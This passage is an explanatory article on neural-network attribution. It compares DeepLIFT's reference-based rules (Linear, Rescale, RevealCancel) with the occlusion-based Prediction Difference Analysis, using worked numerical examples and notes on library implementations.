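# DeepLIFT and Prediction Difference Analysis: how reference-based and occlusion-based explanations of neural networks compare

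## What does an attribution score measure?

DeepLIFT and Prediction Difference Analysis explain single predictions of a neural network. Each method takes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, and gives every part of it a number for its contribution to one of the network's outputs, such as the score for the class "elephant". DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a neutral one. Prediction Difference Analysis replaces small pieces of the input one at a time and records how the prediction changes. A group at Stanford University published DeepLIFT in 2016, and a group at the University of Amsterdam published Prediction Difference Analysis the same year.

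*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task in general form. A network receives an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ and produces a value $S_c(x)$ at an output neuron $c$. An attribution method gives each of the $N$ input features a number, called its attribution score. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a position in a DNA sequence. Its score is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered the output.

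In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "attribution" only for splitting one prediction among its features, while an explanation more broadly may also be a rule or a similar example. They also distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which estimates the effect of an outside intervention on a feature and needs assumptions about how the data arose.

Attribution scores describe the network, which may rely on things that a person would ignore. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), the full paper on Prediction Difference Analysis, compared three image classifiers on a photograph of a balloon. The oldest, AlexNet, seemed to rely more than the others on the surrounding sky. The scores may accurately describe AlexNet here, even though someone who expected them to trace the balloon would see a fault in the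 method.

### Layers, class scores and maps

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. Neuron $j$ multiplies each value $x_i$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds the products and a constant $b_j$, the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $f$:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j).$$

Without $f$, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each feature would contribute its weight times its value. The nonlinearities make attribution hard. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An older one, the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The ReLU is flat on its negative side, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends.

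A classifier ends in one neuron per class. The raw value $S_c$ of such a neuron, the class score, can be any number. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

An attribution method can explain either a class score or a probability, and the choice affects the result. A class score reflects only the evidence for and against its own class, while a probability can also fall because another class's score has risen. Zintgraf and colleagues show the difference with a picture of an elephant for which AlexNet's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three classes looked much alike before the softmax, since similar features support all of them. They diverged after it, and the ears distinguished one kind from the others.

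The value before the last nonlinearity is also preferable for an arithmetical reason. In *Not Just A Black Box*, the first paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) consider two features whose sum, $y = x_1 + x_2$, is passed through a sigmoid. When both features are 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5. Setting $x_1$ to 100 raises the output almost to 1, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. If $x_2$ is also 100, the output hardly rises further, and the same 0.5 is split between the two features, 0.25 each. The score of $x_1$ for the sigmoid output has halved, whereas its score for $y$ would not shrink, because $x_1$ adds 100 to $y$ in both cases.

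For images, researchers usually arrange the scores in the shape of the picture and colour them red for positive and blue for negative. The result is an attribution map, often called a heatmap or a saliency map.

### What a small change would do

The simplest score is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for image classifiers, and it goes by the name of gradient saliency:

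$$s_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields this number for every pixel in a single backward pass. A saliency map shows the number's absolute value, so a slight change to a bright pixel would change the class score considerably. The absolute value hides whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class, which is why Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their experiments.

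There is a more basic difficulty, which they explain with a model so simple that no network is needed. An investor puts two sums, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into two funds, and a linear formula predicts the capital after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the investor should put the next dollar into the second fund, where it will bring almost ten times as much. Suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first fund and 1,000 into the second. These sums grow to 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so more than nine tenths of the final 115,000 comes from the fund with the smaller derivative.

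Both rankings are correct, but one measures the effect of a small change to the current input, while the other measures how much each feature has contributed to the current output. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, although both deal with a single input. Local attribution is useful to someone who wants to alter the output, for example by finding an adversarial perturbation, a minimal change to an image that makes a classifier go wrong. People who ask why a network gave a certain answer usually want global attribution.

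The products 105,000 and 10,000 are an instance of gradient × input, the derivative multiplied by the feature's own value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Researchers first multiplied the gradient by the input because it made maps sharper. Shrikumar and colleagues give a firmer justification in their 2016 paper: the product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. Gradient × input therefore implicitly compares the actual input with one in which every feature is zero.

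The scores depend on the choice to measure from zero, and a different starting point can change them. If the investor already had 90,000 dollars in the first fund and nothing in the second, and wants to know what the latest deposits have added, the differences are 10,000 and 1,000 dollars, and their contributions are 10,500 and 10,000 dollars. The ratio between the two contributions was more than ten to one when measured from zero, but they are now almost equal, even though the model and the input are unchanged. The starting amounts, here 90,000 dollars and nothing, are the reference input.

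### When the gradient is zero

In a linear model the derivative is the same everywhere, so one derivative is enough to work out every contribution. In a network it can vanish exactly where a feature has done its work. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the full paper on DeepLIFT, show this with a network of two inputs:

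$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2).$$

When both inputs are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so $y$ is 0. When both are 1, the ReLU receives $-1$ and returns 0, so $y$ is 1. If $i_1$ then rises slightly to 1.01, the ReLU receives $-1.01$ and still returns 0, so $y$ doesn't change. Both derivatives at (1, 1) are zero, and so is gradient × input, even though only $i_1$ and $i_2$ can have moved $y$ from 0 to 1.

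Saturation occurs when the output no longer responds to small changes in a feature that helped produce it. This can happen in many places in practical networks. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper gives the example of recurrent networks, which process sequences and use sigmoid gates to control what they keep in memory. A gate that is fully open or fully shut has a gradient close to zero, though its position may matter a great deal. A ReLU that outputs zero also has a zero gradient, but its inactivity can be informative if it would have been active on a neutral input.

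Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formalized this complaint as a requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. If an input and its reference differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradients violate this requirement for a one-variable version of the network above, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at the reference $x' = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the derivative at 2 is zero.

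Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients on the whole way from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line between the two inputs, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from one end to the other. In the network with two inputs, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Each derivative is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 after that, so its average is one half. Each input changes by 1, so each receives a score of 0.5.

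The two scores add up to 1, the amount by which $y$ rose. This property, called completeness, means that the scores of all features add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients has it for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which includes networks built from ReLUs and sigmoids. Completeness matters most when the size of the output is important and not just which class ranks first, as in their example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. On a computer, a finite sum replaces the integral, and they say this takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations per input.

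The method still needs a reference input from its user. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that blaming an outcome on any cause involves a comparison with what would have happened without that cause, and the reference input represents this absence. They recommend an input on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object recognition. The straight line from the reference to the input is also a choice, and other paths may distribute the credit differently. They defend it with a theorem that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight one always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have the same value as each other in both the input and the reference.

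### Comparing and removing

DeepLIFT also uses a reference input, but it doesn't follow a path between the reference and the actual input. It runs the network once on each, computes the difference in every neuron's activation, and passes these differences back from the output to the features. A difference can be large even where the gradient is zero, so a feature can still receive a score when neurons are saturated.

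Prediction Difference Analysis belongs to another line of work, which takes parts of the input away and runs the network again. In the simplest version, occlusion, a fixed value such as zero replaces a feature, and the score is the resulting drop in the output:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

This number measures an actual change in the output, and computing it requires no access to the inside of the network. It does require at least one more run for every part removed. Saturation can still affect the result. In the network with two inputs, removing $i_1$ alone leaves $y$ at 1.

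Removal is the older of the two ideas. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 to score a feature by comparing a classifier's prediction with the prediction it would make if that feature's value were unknown. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the 2008 method to images by replacing whole patches with plausible pixel values rather than plain grey. The full papers on DeepLIFT and Prediction Difference Analysis both followed in 2017.

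Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and two of the questions they use to sort the field fit DeepLIFT and Prediction Difference Analysis well. A DeepLIFT user has to ask "Compared to what?", because the scores depend on the reference input. A user of Prediction Difference Analysis has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, because a network cannot run on an image with part of it missing.

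Both approaches have since become standard. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which derives attribution methods from game theory, compares existing methods and includes DeepLIFT, but only for convolutional networks, long the usual type for images. *LiteInception* (2026), on fault diagnosis in light aircraft, uses occlusion, a simpler method related to Prediction Difference Analysis, alongside gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises users of DeepLIFT to try several reference inputs and to check the scores against Integrated Gradients or occlusion.

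This success has given the word "baseline" two meanings. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the reference input, as do many later papers. In experimental work it also means an established method that a new one is compared with. *Playing the network backward* uses the word in both senses, with a black image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and a group of older methods as baselines for comparison. The DeepLIFT papers' term, "reference input", avoids the confusion.

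## How does DeepLIFT compute scores from a reference input?

To explain a prediction with DeepLIFT, a user needs the trained network, the input in question and a reference input that suits the task, such as an all-black image for a network that reads white digits on a black background. The computation then has five steps:

1. Run the network on the reference input and store the activation of every neuron.
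2. Run it on the actual input and subtract the stored activations, which gives every neuron's difference-from-reference.
3. Use these differences to work out a multiplier for each step from one neuron to the next.
4. Combine the multipliers backwards, from the output to the input features.
5. Multiply each feature's combined multiplier by the feature's own difference-from-reference. The product is its attribution score.

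This takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many features the input has.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Let $t$ be a neuron's activation on the actual input and $t^0$ its activation on the reference input, so that its difference-from-reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be a set of earlier neurons that is just sufficient to compute $t$, such as a whole layer. Shrikumar and colleagues write $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ for the part of $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT assigns to $\Delta x_i$, and they require

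$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

This is completeness, under the name summation-to-delta. It applies to hidden layers as well as to the input features.

The multiplier is the contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

A derivative is also a change in the output divided by a change in the input, but for an infinitely small change. The multiplier covers the whole distance from the reference to the actual value. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do. If inputs $x_i$ feed a layer of neurons $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

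$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}.$$

With this chain rule, the scores for the whole network are complete if the scores at each layer are. If we multiply both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and sum over $i$, the left side becomes the total of the scores. On the right, the terms $\Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}$ sum over $i$ to $\Delta y_j$ if the first layer is complete, and the terms $\Delta y_j\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}$ then sum over $j$ to $\Delta z$ if the second layer is. DeepLIFT therefore only needs, for each kind of operation, a rule that preserves the total at that operation. A single operation without such a rule is enough to make the network's total wrong.

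### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same in both runs and cancels:

$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta x_i, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i.$$

This is the Linear rule, which covers fully connected and convolutional layers. Because the bias cancels, DeepLIFT never assigns a contribution to it.

A nonlinearity $y = f(x)$ such as the ReLU or the sigmoid has only one input, so completeness assigns the whole of $\Delta y$ to $\Delta x$. This gives the Rescale rule:

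$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x) - f(x^0)}{x - x^0}.$$

This ratio is the slope of the straight line through the reference point and the actual point on the graph of $f$. For a ReLU, it is 1 if both inputs are positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if they have opposite signs. When $x$ is very close to $x^0$, the division becomes numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

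The Rescale rule solves the saturation problem in the previous section's network, $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. The table gives the network's values for the reference input (0, 0) and the actual input (1, 1).

| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ and $i_2$, each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
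| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to $z$ is its weight, −1. The multiplier is $-1/-2 = 0.5$ for the ReLU and −1 for the last step. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, and each input changed by 1, so each receives a score of 0.5. The gradient vanished because the derivative of the ReLU at $z = -1$ is zero.

Inputs with unequal weights receive unequal shares. If the network contained $2i_2$ in place of $i_2$, $z$ would fall by 3, the ReLU's multiplier would be one third, and the scores would be one third for $i_1$ and two thirds for $i_2$. In an example from the 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues, an inactive ReLU lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, and the two inputs share the loss of 0.4 in the same proportions.

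Gradients can also change abruptly, which makes gradient × input scores jump, and the Rescale rule avoids these jumps. Suppose a single ReLU has a bias of −10, so $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, and the reference is 0. At $x = 9.9$, the output, the gradient and gradient × input are all zero. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of 10.1. The scores add up to the output only if the bias has a score of −10. The Rescale rule instead multiplies the difference from the reference, 10.1, by $0.1/10.1$, which gives $x$ a score of 0.1, equal to the output. This score rises continuously from zero as $x$ passes 10.

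### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule looks only at the net change that arrives at a nonlinearity, so it misses contributions that have cancelled each other on the way. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that returns the smaller of two numbers:

$$o = \min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

Let the reference be (0, 0) and the input (3, 2), so that $o$ is 2. The ReLU receives $3 - 2 = 1$ and returns 1. Its multiplier is 1, so the contributions 3 and −2 pass through unchanged. The minus sign in front of the ReLU turns them into −3 and 2. Since $i_1$ also contributes 3 directly to the output, its total contribution is 0, while that of $i_2$ is 2. Yet the output would have stayed at 0 if $i_1$ had stayed at 0. Gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to the smaller input, $i_2$.

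The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative contributions that arrive at a nonlinearity, so that $\Delta x = \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-$. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once without the other part and once with the other part already in place, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

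$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big].$$

Each part has its own multiplier:

$$m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta y^+} = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta x^+}, \qquad m_{\Delta x^- \Delta y^-} = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta x^-}.$$

An average over both orders is the Shapley value of the two parts, a way of dividing credit that comes from cooperative game theory.

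In the example, $\Delta x^+$ is 3 and $\Delta x^-$ is −2. The positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 when added first and from 0 to 1 when added after the negative part, so its average effect is $\Delta y^+ = 2$. The negative part has no effect when added first, because the ReLU's output is already zero, and lowers the output from 3 to 1 when added after the positive part, so its average effect is $\Delta y^- = -1$. The two averages still add up to 1, the actual change in the ReLU's output. Subtracting them from the inputs' direct contributions gives $3 - 2 = 1$ for $i_1$ and $0 - (-1) = 1$ for $i_2$, so each input now receives half of the minimum.

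The Linear rule sorts the products $w_i \Delta x_i$ by sign and adds up the positive and negative ones separately. If a neuron's positive and negative parts cancel exactly, then $\Delta x_i = 0$. A multiplier of zero would satisfy completeness but give neither part any credit, so Shrikumar and colleagues assign half the weight, $0.5\,w_i$, to each of the two sums.

If all contributions to a nonlinearity have the same sign, the two rules agree, so RevealCancel also gives 0.5 and 0.5 in the saturated network. They can differ greatly at a neuron that has not fired. Suppose the ReLU with a bias of −10 receives contributions of 12 and −9. Their sum of 3 is below the threshold of 10, so the output stays at zero, the Rescale multiplier is zero, and no contribution passes back through the neuron. The positive part alone would have produced an output of 2, and RevealCancel assigns +1 to it and −1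 to the negative part.

Such scores may be informative or may be noise. In the minimum network at (2, 3), the ReLU is also inactive, and the scores are 1 and 1 only because RevealCancel passes +1 and −1 through it. In a network trained on DNA, a convolutional neuron often detects a short pattern, and a sum below its threshold may reflect only a chance resemblance to that pattern. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer Rescale in the convolutional layers of such networks and RevealCancel in the fully connected ones, and their DeepLIFT library uses this combination by default for genomics. On handwritten digits, they got better results with RevealCancel throughout.

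### Which output to explain

The backward pass can start at any neuron. The DeepLIFT papers recommend starting at the class score before the softmax or sigmoid, to avoid the shrinking scores shown in the previous section's sigmoid example.

Class scores have a drawback of their own, because a feature may raise all of them equally. The softmax then returns the same probabilities as before, yet the feature has a positive score for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct this by subtracting the feature's average contribution to all $n$ classes. If $C_k$ is its contribution to class $k$, the corrected score is

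$$C_k' = C_k - \frac{C_1 + \cdots + C_n}{n}.$$

A feature that contributes 5, 2 and 2 to three classes has an average contribution of 3, so its corrected scores are 2, −1 and −1. A feature that contributes 3 to every class gets corrected scores of zero. For any one class, the corrected scores of all features add up to the change in that class's score minus the average change over all classes.

In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend a similar correction at the input of DNA networks. These networks usually represent each position by four numbers, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Suppose a neuron has the weights 5, 5, 5 and 7 for the letters A, C, G and T. With an all-zero reference, an A would receive a score of 5, even though replacing it with C or G would not change the neuron's activation. Subtracting the mean, 5.5, from each weight and adding it to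 the bias leaves the activation the same for every real sequence, since exactly one of the four inputs is always 1. An A then contributes −0.5 and a T contributes 1.5. The all-zero reference also becomes meaningful, because it now gives the neuron the average of its activations for the four letters.

### Products and gates

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is gradient × input with two changes. The difference-from-reference replaces the input, and the Rescale ratio replaces the derivative at every nonlinearity:

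$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}.$$

The symbol $\partial^g$ stands for ordinary backpropagation with $g$ in place of $f'$. A programmer can therefore implement DeepLIFT in standard neural network software by overriding only the derivatives of a few functions.

The shortcut fails when a network multiplies two activations. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with

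$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

With the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), both factors rise from 0 to 1, and so does $h$. The first ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5, and the second ReLU's multiplier is 1. The ordinary derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 1 in both cases here. The scores are $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$ for $x_2$. They add up to 2, though the output rose by only 1.

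The 2016 preprint already had a remedy. For a product $ab$,

$$\Delta(ab) = \Delta a\,\Big(b^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta b\Big) + \Delta b\,\Big(a^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta a\Big),$$

so the expressions in brackets can serve as multipliers. Each is the value of the other factor halfway between reference and input. In the example both are 0.5, the scores become 0.5 and 0.5, and completeness holds again. The split is not the only complete one: Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. The rules of the 2017 paper cover only linear layers and single-input nonlinearities, and its conclusion leaves the application to recurrent networks open.

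Products are common in recurrent networks, whose gates multiply the signals that pass through them. Ancona and colleagues found that their formulation of DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, and they advise against using it on such networks. Their formulation uses ordinary gradients at the products. They did not test the midpoint rule, so their finding does not count against it.

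Many current language models also contain gates, in blocks called gated multilayer perceptrons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a related backward method, RelP, and halves the gradient wherever two activations multiply. Without this "half rule", every path through a gated block would count double, as in the example above. The half rule is the midpoint rule when both factors are zero at the reference, since $b^0 + \tfrac12\Delta b$ then equals $\tfrac12 b$.

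### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose two more problems. Their attention layers replace the vector of each token (a word, part of a word or image patch) by a weighted average of vectors computed from all tokens, called values. The weights come from a softmax over comparisons between tokens:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

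Here $Q$ and $K$ are two more sets of vectors computed from the tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of each vector. The layer then multiplies $A$ by the values, and both depend on the input. The softmax adds a difficulty because it has many inputs, and the Rescale rule is designed for functions with one. Layer normalisation is also a problem because it subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, so each output depends on all the features.

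Most of the work on these operations is about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older backward method that distributes the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule if the reference is zero, the network has no biases and its nonlinearities output 0 for an input of 0.

*Playing the network backward* describes two ways of adapting LRP to attention. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP) treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants and propagates relevance only through the values. AttnLRP also propagates it through the softmax and the product of $Q$ and $K$. Like CP-LRP, RelP freezes the attention weights and the scale of its normalisation layers. This makes the network linear at these places, so completeness holds for the network with those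 quantities frozen. However, a word whose only effect is to direct attention to another word gets no credit for it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one token is removed. On the sentiment data set SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Skipping the softmax improved the correlation most in the middle and late layers. The study also found that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The gap in correlation is large, but leave-one-out is an imperfect measure because it can miss a token's contribution when another token can replace it. These results are for LRP, and a reference-based rule for the softmax might do better or worse.

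For normalisation, DeepLIFT's existing rules are enough. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which develops reference-based rules for the image model VMamba, breaks the layer into small steps:

$$\xi = x - \mathrm{mean}(x), \qquad v = \mathrm{mean}(\xi^2), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat{x} = r\,\xi.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The first step is linear. The last step is a product, so the midpoint rule applies to it. The Rescale ratio $\Delta r/\Delta v$ is used to propagate contributions from the scale $r$ back to the variance $v$.

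For example, two features might go from (1, −1) on the reference input to (2, −2) on the actual input. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $r$ falls from 1 to 0.5 as the features double, so the normalised values stay at (1, −1). If a reference-based method froze $r$ at 0.5, the scores for the first normalised value would add up to 0.5, even though that value has not changed. With the midpoint rule, the rise in $\xi_1$ contributes 0.75 and the fall in $r$ contributes −0.75, and both features get a score of zero.

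*MambaLIFT* uses the chain rule to prove completeness for the whole network, operation by operation. It cautions that completeness is an "accounting property", which doesn't guarantee that the scores are unique or that they predict what happens when the input changes. Sarpong and Commey list addition, concatenation, group normalisation and attention as operations that can make DeepLIFT's scores differ from those of Integrated Gradients. Addition and concatenation are linear, so they don't break completeness.

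### Max-pooling

Convolutional networks often contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The 2016 preprint assigns the entire change in the maximum to whichever input is now the largest:

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = \mathbf{1}\{x_i = y\}\,\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x_i}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule works well as long as the same input is the largest in both runs. But if two activations are (4, 0) on the reference input and (1, 3) on the actual one, the maximum falls from 4 to 3, and the rule assigns the change of −1 to the second activation, which rose by 3, and 0 to the first, which fell by 3. If the activations are (4, 3) on the reference input and (1, 3) on the actual one, the second is the largest on the actual input but hasn't changed. The formula then divides by zero, and no multiplier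 applied to a change of 0 can produce the change of −1 in the maximum.

Another rule in the same preprint avoids both problems. The preprint presents it for maxout units, which return the largest of several weighted sums. Max-pooling is the special case in which each sum is a single activation. The rule follows the straight line from reference to input and multiplies each activation's change by the fraction of the line on which that activation is the largest. From (4, 0) to (1, 3), the first activation is larger for the first two thirds of the line, so its contribution is $-3 \times \tfrac23 = -2$. The second is larger for the last third and contributes $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$. The contributions sum to −1, which matches the change in the maximum from 4 to 3. From (4, 3) to (1, 3), the contributions are −1 and 0.

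The 2017 paper nevertheless lists max operations among its open questions, and its digit classifier has no pooling layers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes another workaround, in which the software can treat a max-pooling layer as an average in the backward pass, spreading the credit over all the activations in the pool. Completeness is then no longer guaranteed at that layer, because the average can change by a different amount from the maximum. If the activations go from (4, 0) to (1, 3), for example, the maximum falls from 4 to 3 but the average stays at 2.

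### What the libraries implement

DeepLIFT's developers tested their library with TensorFlow 1.7 and Keras 2.0, which are now long out of date. The library offers both rules, but users of other frameworks have to rebuild their network from the library's layers. Koenen and Wright's R package innsight also offers both rules, with Rescale as the default.

Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, has only the Rescale rule, so it gives scores of 0 and 2 for the minimum network at (3, 2). According to its *DeepLift* page, later releases will support RevealCancel. Captum overrides gradients only for a small set of nonlinearities, and its developers have to add any others separately, according to its *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. It also can't reach the operations inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, according to a note in the source code. More recent Captum code runs the actual and reference inputs together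 as one batch and has rules for operations written as function calls rather than as layers.

PyHealth, a library for medical data, applies the Rescale rule to the ReLU, the sigmoid and the similarly S-shaped hyperbolic tangent. It uses ordinary gradients for everything else. A comment in its code equates this with the Linear rule, but that is correct only for linear operations. For a product, ordinary gradients give the scores of 1 and 1 from the example above, and for other curved activations, the saturation problem returns.

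In genomics, users often average the scores over several reference sequences. The tangermeme library's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares its version of this procedure with Captum's and notes that users usually keep only the scores for the letters present in the input sequence.

Convolutional networks remain the easiest case. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) used Captum to explain a network that tells cats, dogs and birds apart, with an all-black image as the reference. The network consists of convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLUs, max-pooling and a final sigmoid. The Linear rule covers batch normalisation because, unlike layer normalisation, it uses a mean and spread that are fixed after training. Max-pooling is the only part that neither the Linear nor the Rescale rule handles. They leave transformers to future work.

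With any of these libraries, a user can check for a missing rule by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two outputs. In the product example, the sum would be 2 and the difference 1. This check can't detect when a correct total is poorly divided among the inputs, as when Rescale gives scores of 0 and 2 for the minimum of 3 and 2.

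## How does Prediction Difference Analysis remove part of an input?

Unlike DeepLIFT, which needs the activation of every neuron, Prediction Difference Analysis needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It compares $p(c \mid \mathbf{x})$, the probability of class $c$ for the full input $\mathbf{x}$, with $p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$, the probability when the feature $x_i$ is unknown.

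In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered three ways to obtain the second probability. A few classifiers, such as naive Bayes, accept a feature marked as unknown. Retraining the classifier without the feature is possible in principle, but an image has far too many features for that. They therefore simulated the absence of a feature by running the classifier with each of the feature's possible values and averaging the results. Each value counts according to its probability given the other features:

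$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}, x_i).$$

The weights $p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$ are hard to model when there are many features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified the sum by assuming that each feature is independent of the others:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{x_i} p(x_i)\; p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}, x_i).$$

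Here $p(x_i)$ is usually just the frequency of each value in the data.

The exact sum and the approximation can give quite different results. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in real images are always both white or both black, equally often. A classifier gives a class a probability of 0.9 if both are white, 0.1 if both are black and 0.5 if they differ. In an image where both are white, the exact sum leaves the probability at 0.9 when the first pixel is unknown, because the second is white and so the first must be too. The approximation treats black and white as equally likely and gives $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$. The drop comes entirely from including a mixed pair, which never occurs in real images.

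### Weight of evidence

The two probabilities still have to become a score. Zintgraf and colleagues use a measure from the 2008 paper, the weight of evidence, which compares odds:

$$\mathrm{WE}_i(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid \mathbf{x}) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6, so the score is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$. Each halving of the odds adds 1 to the score.

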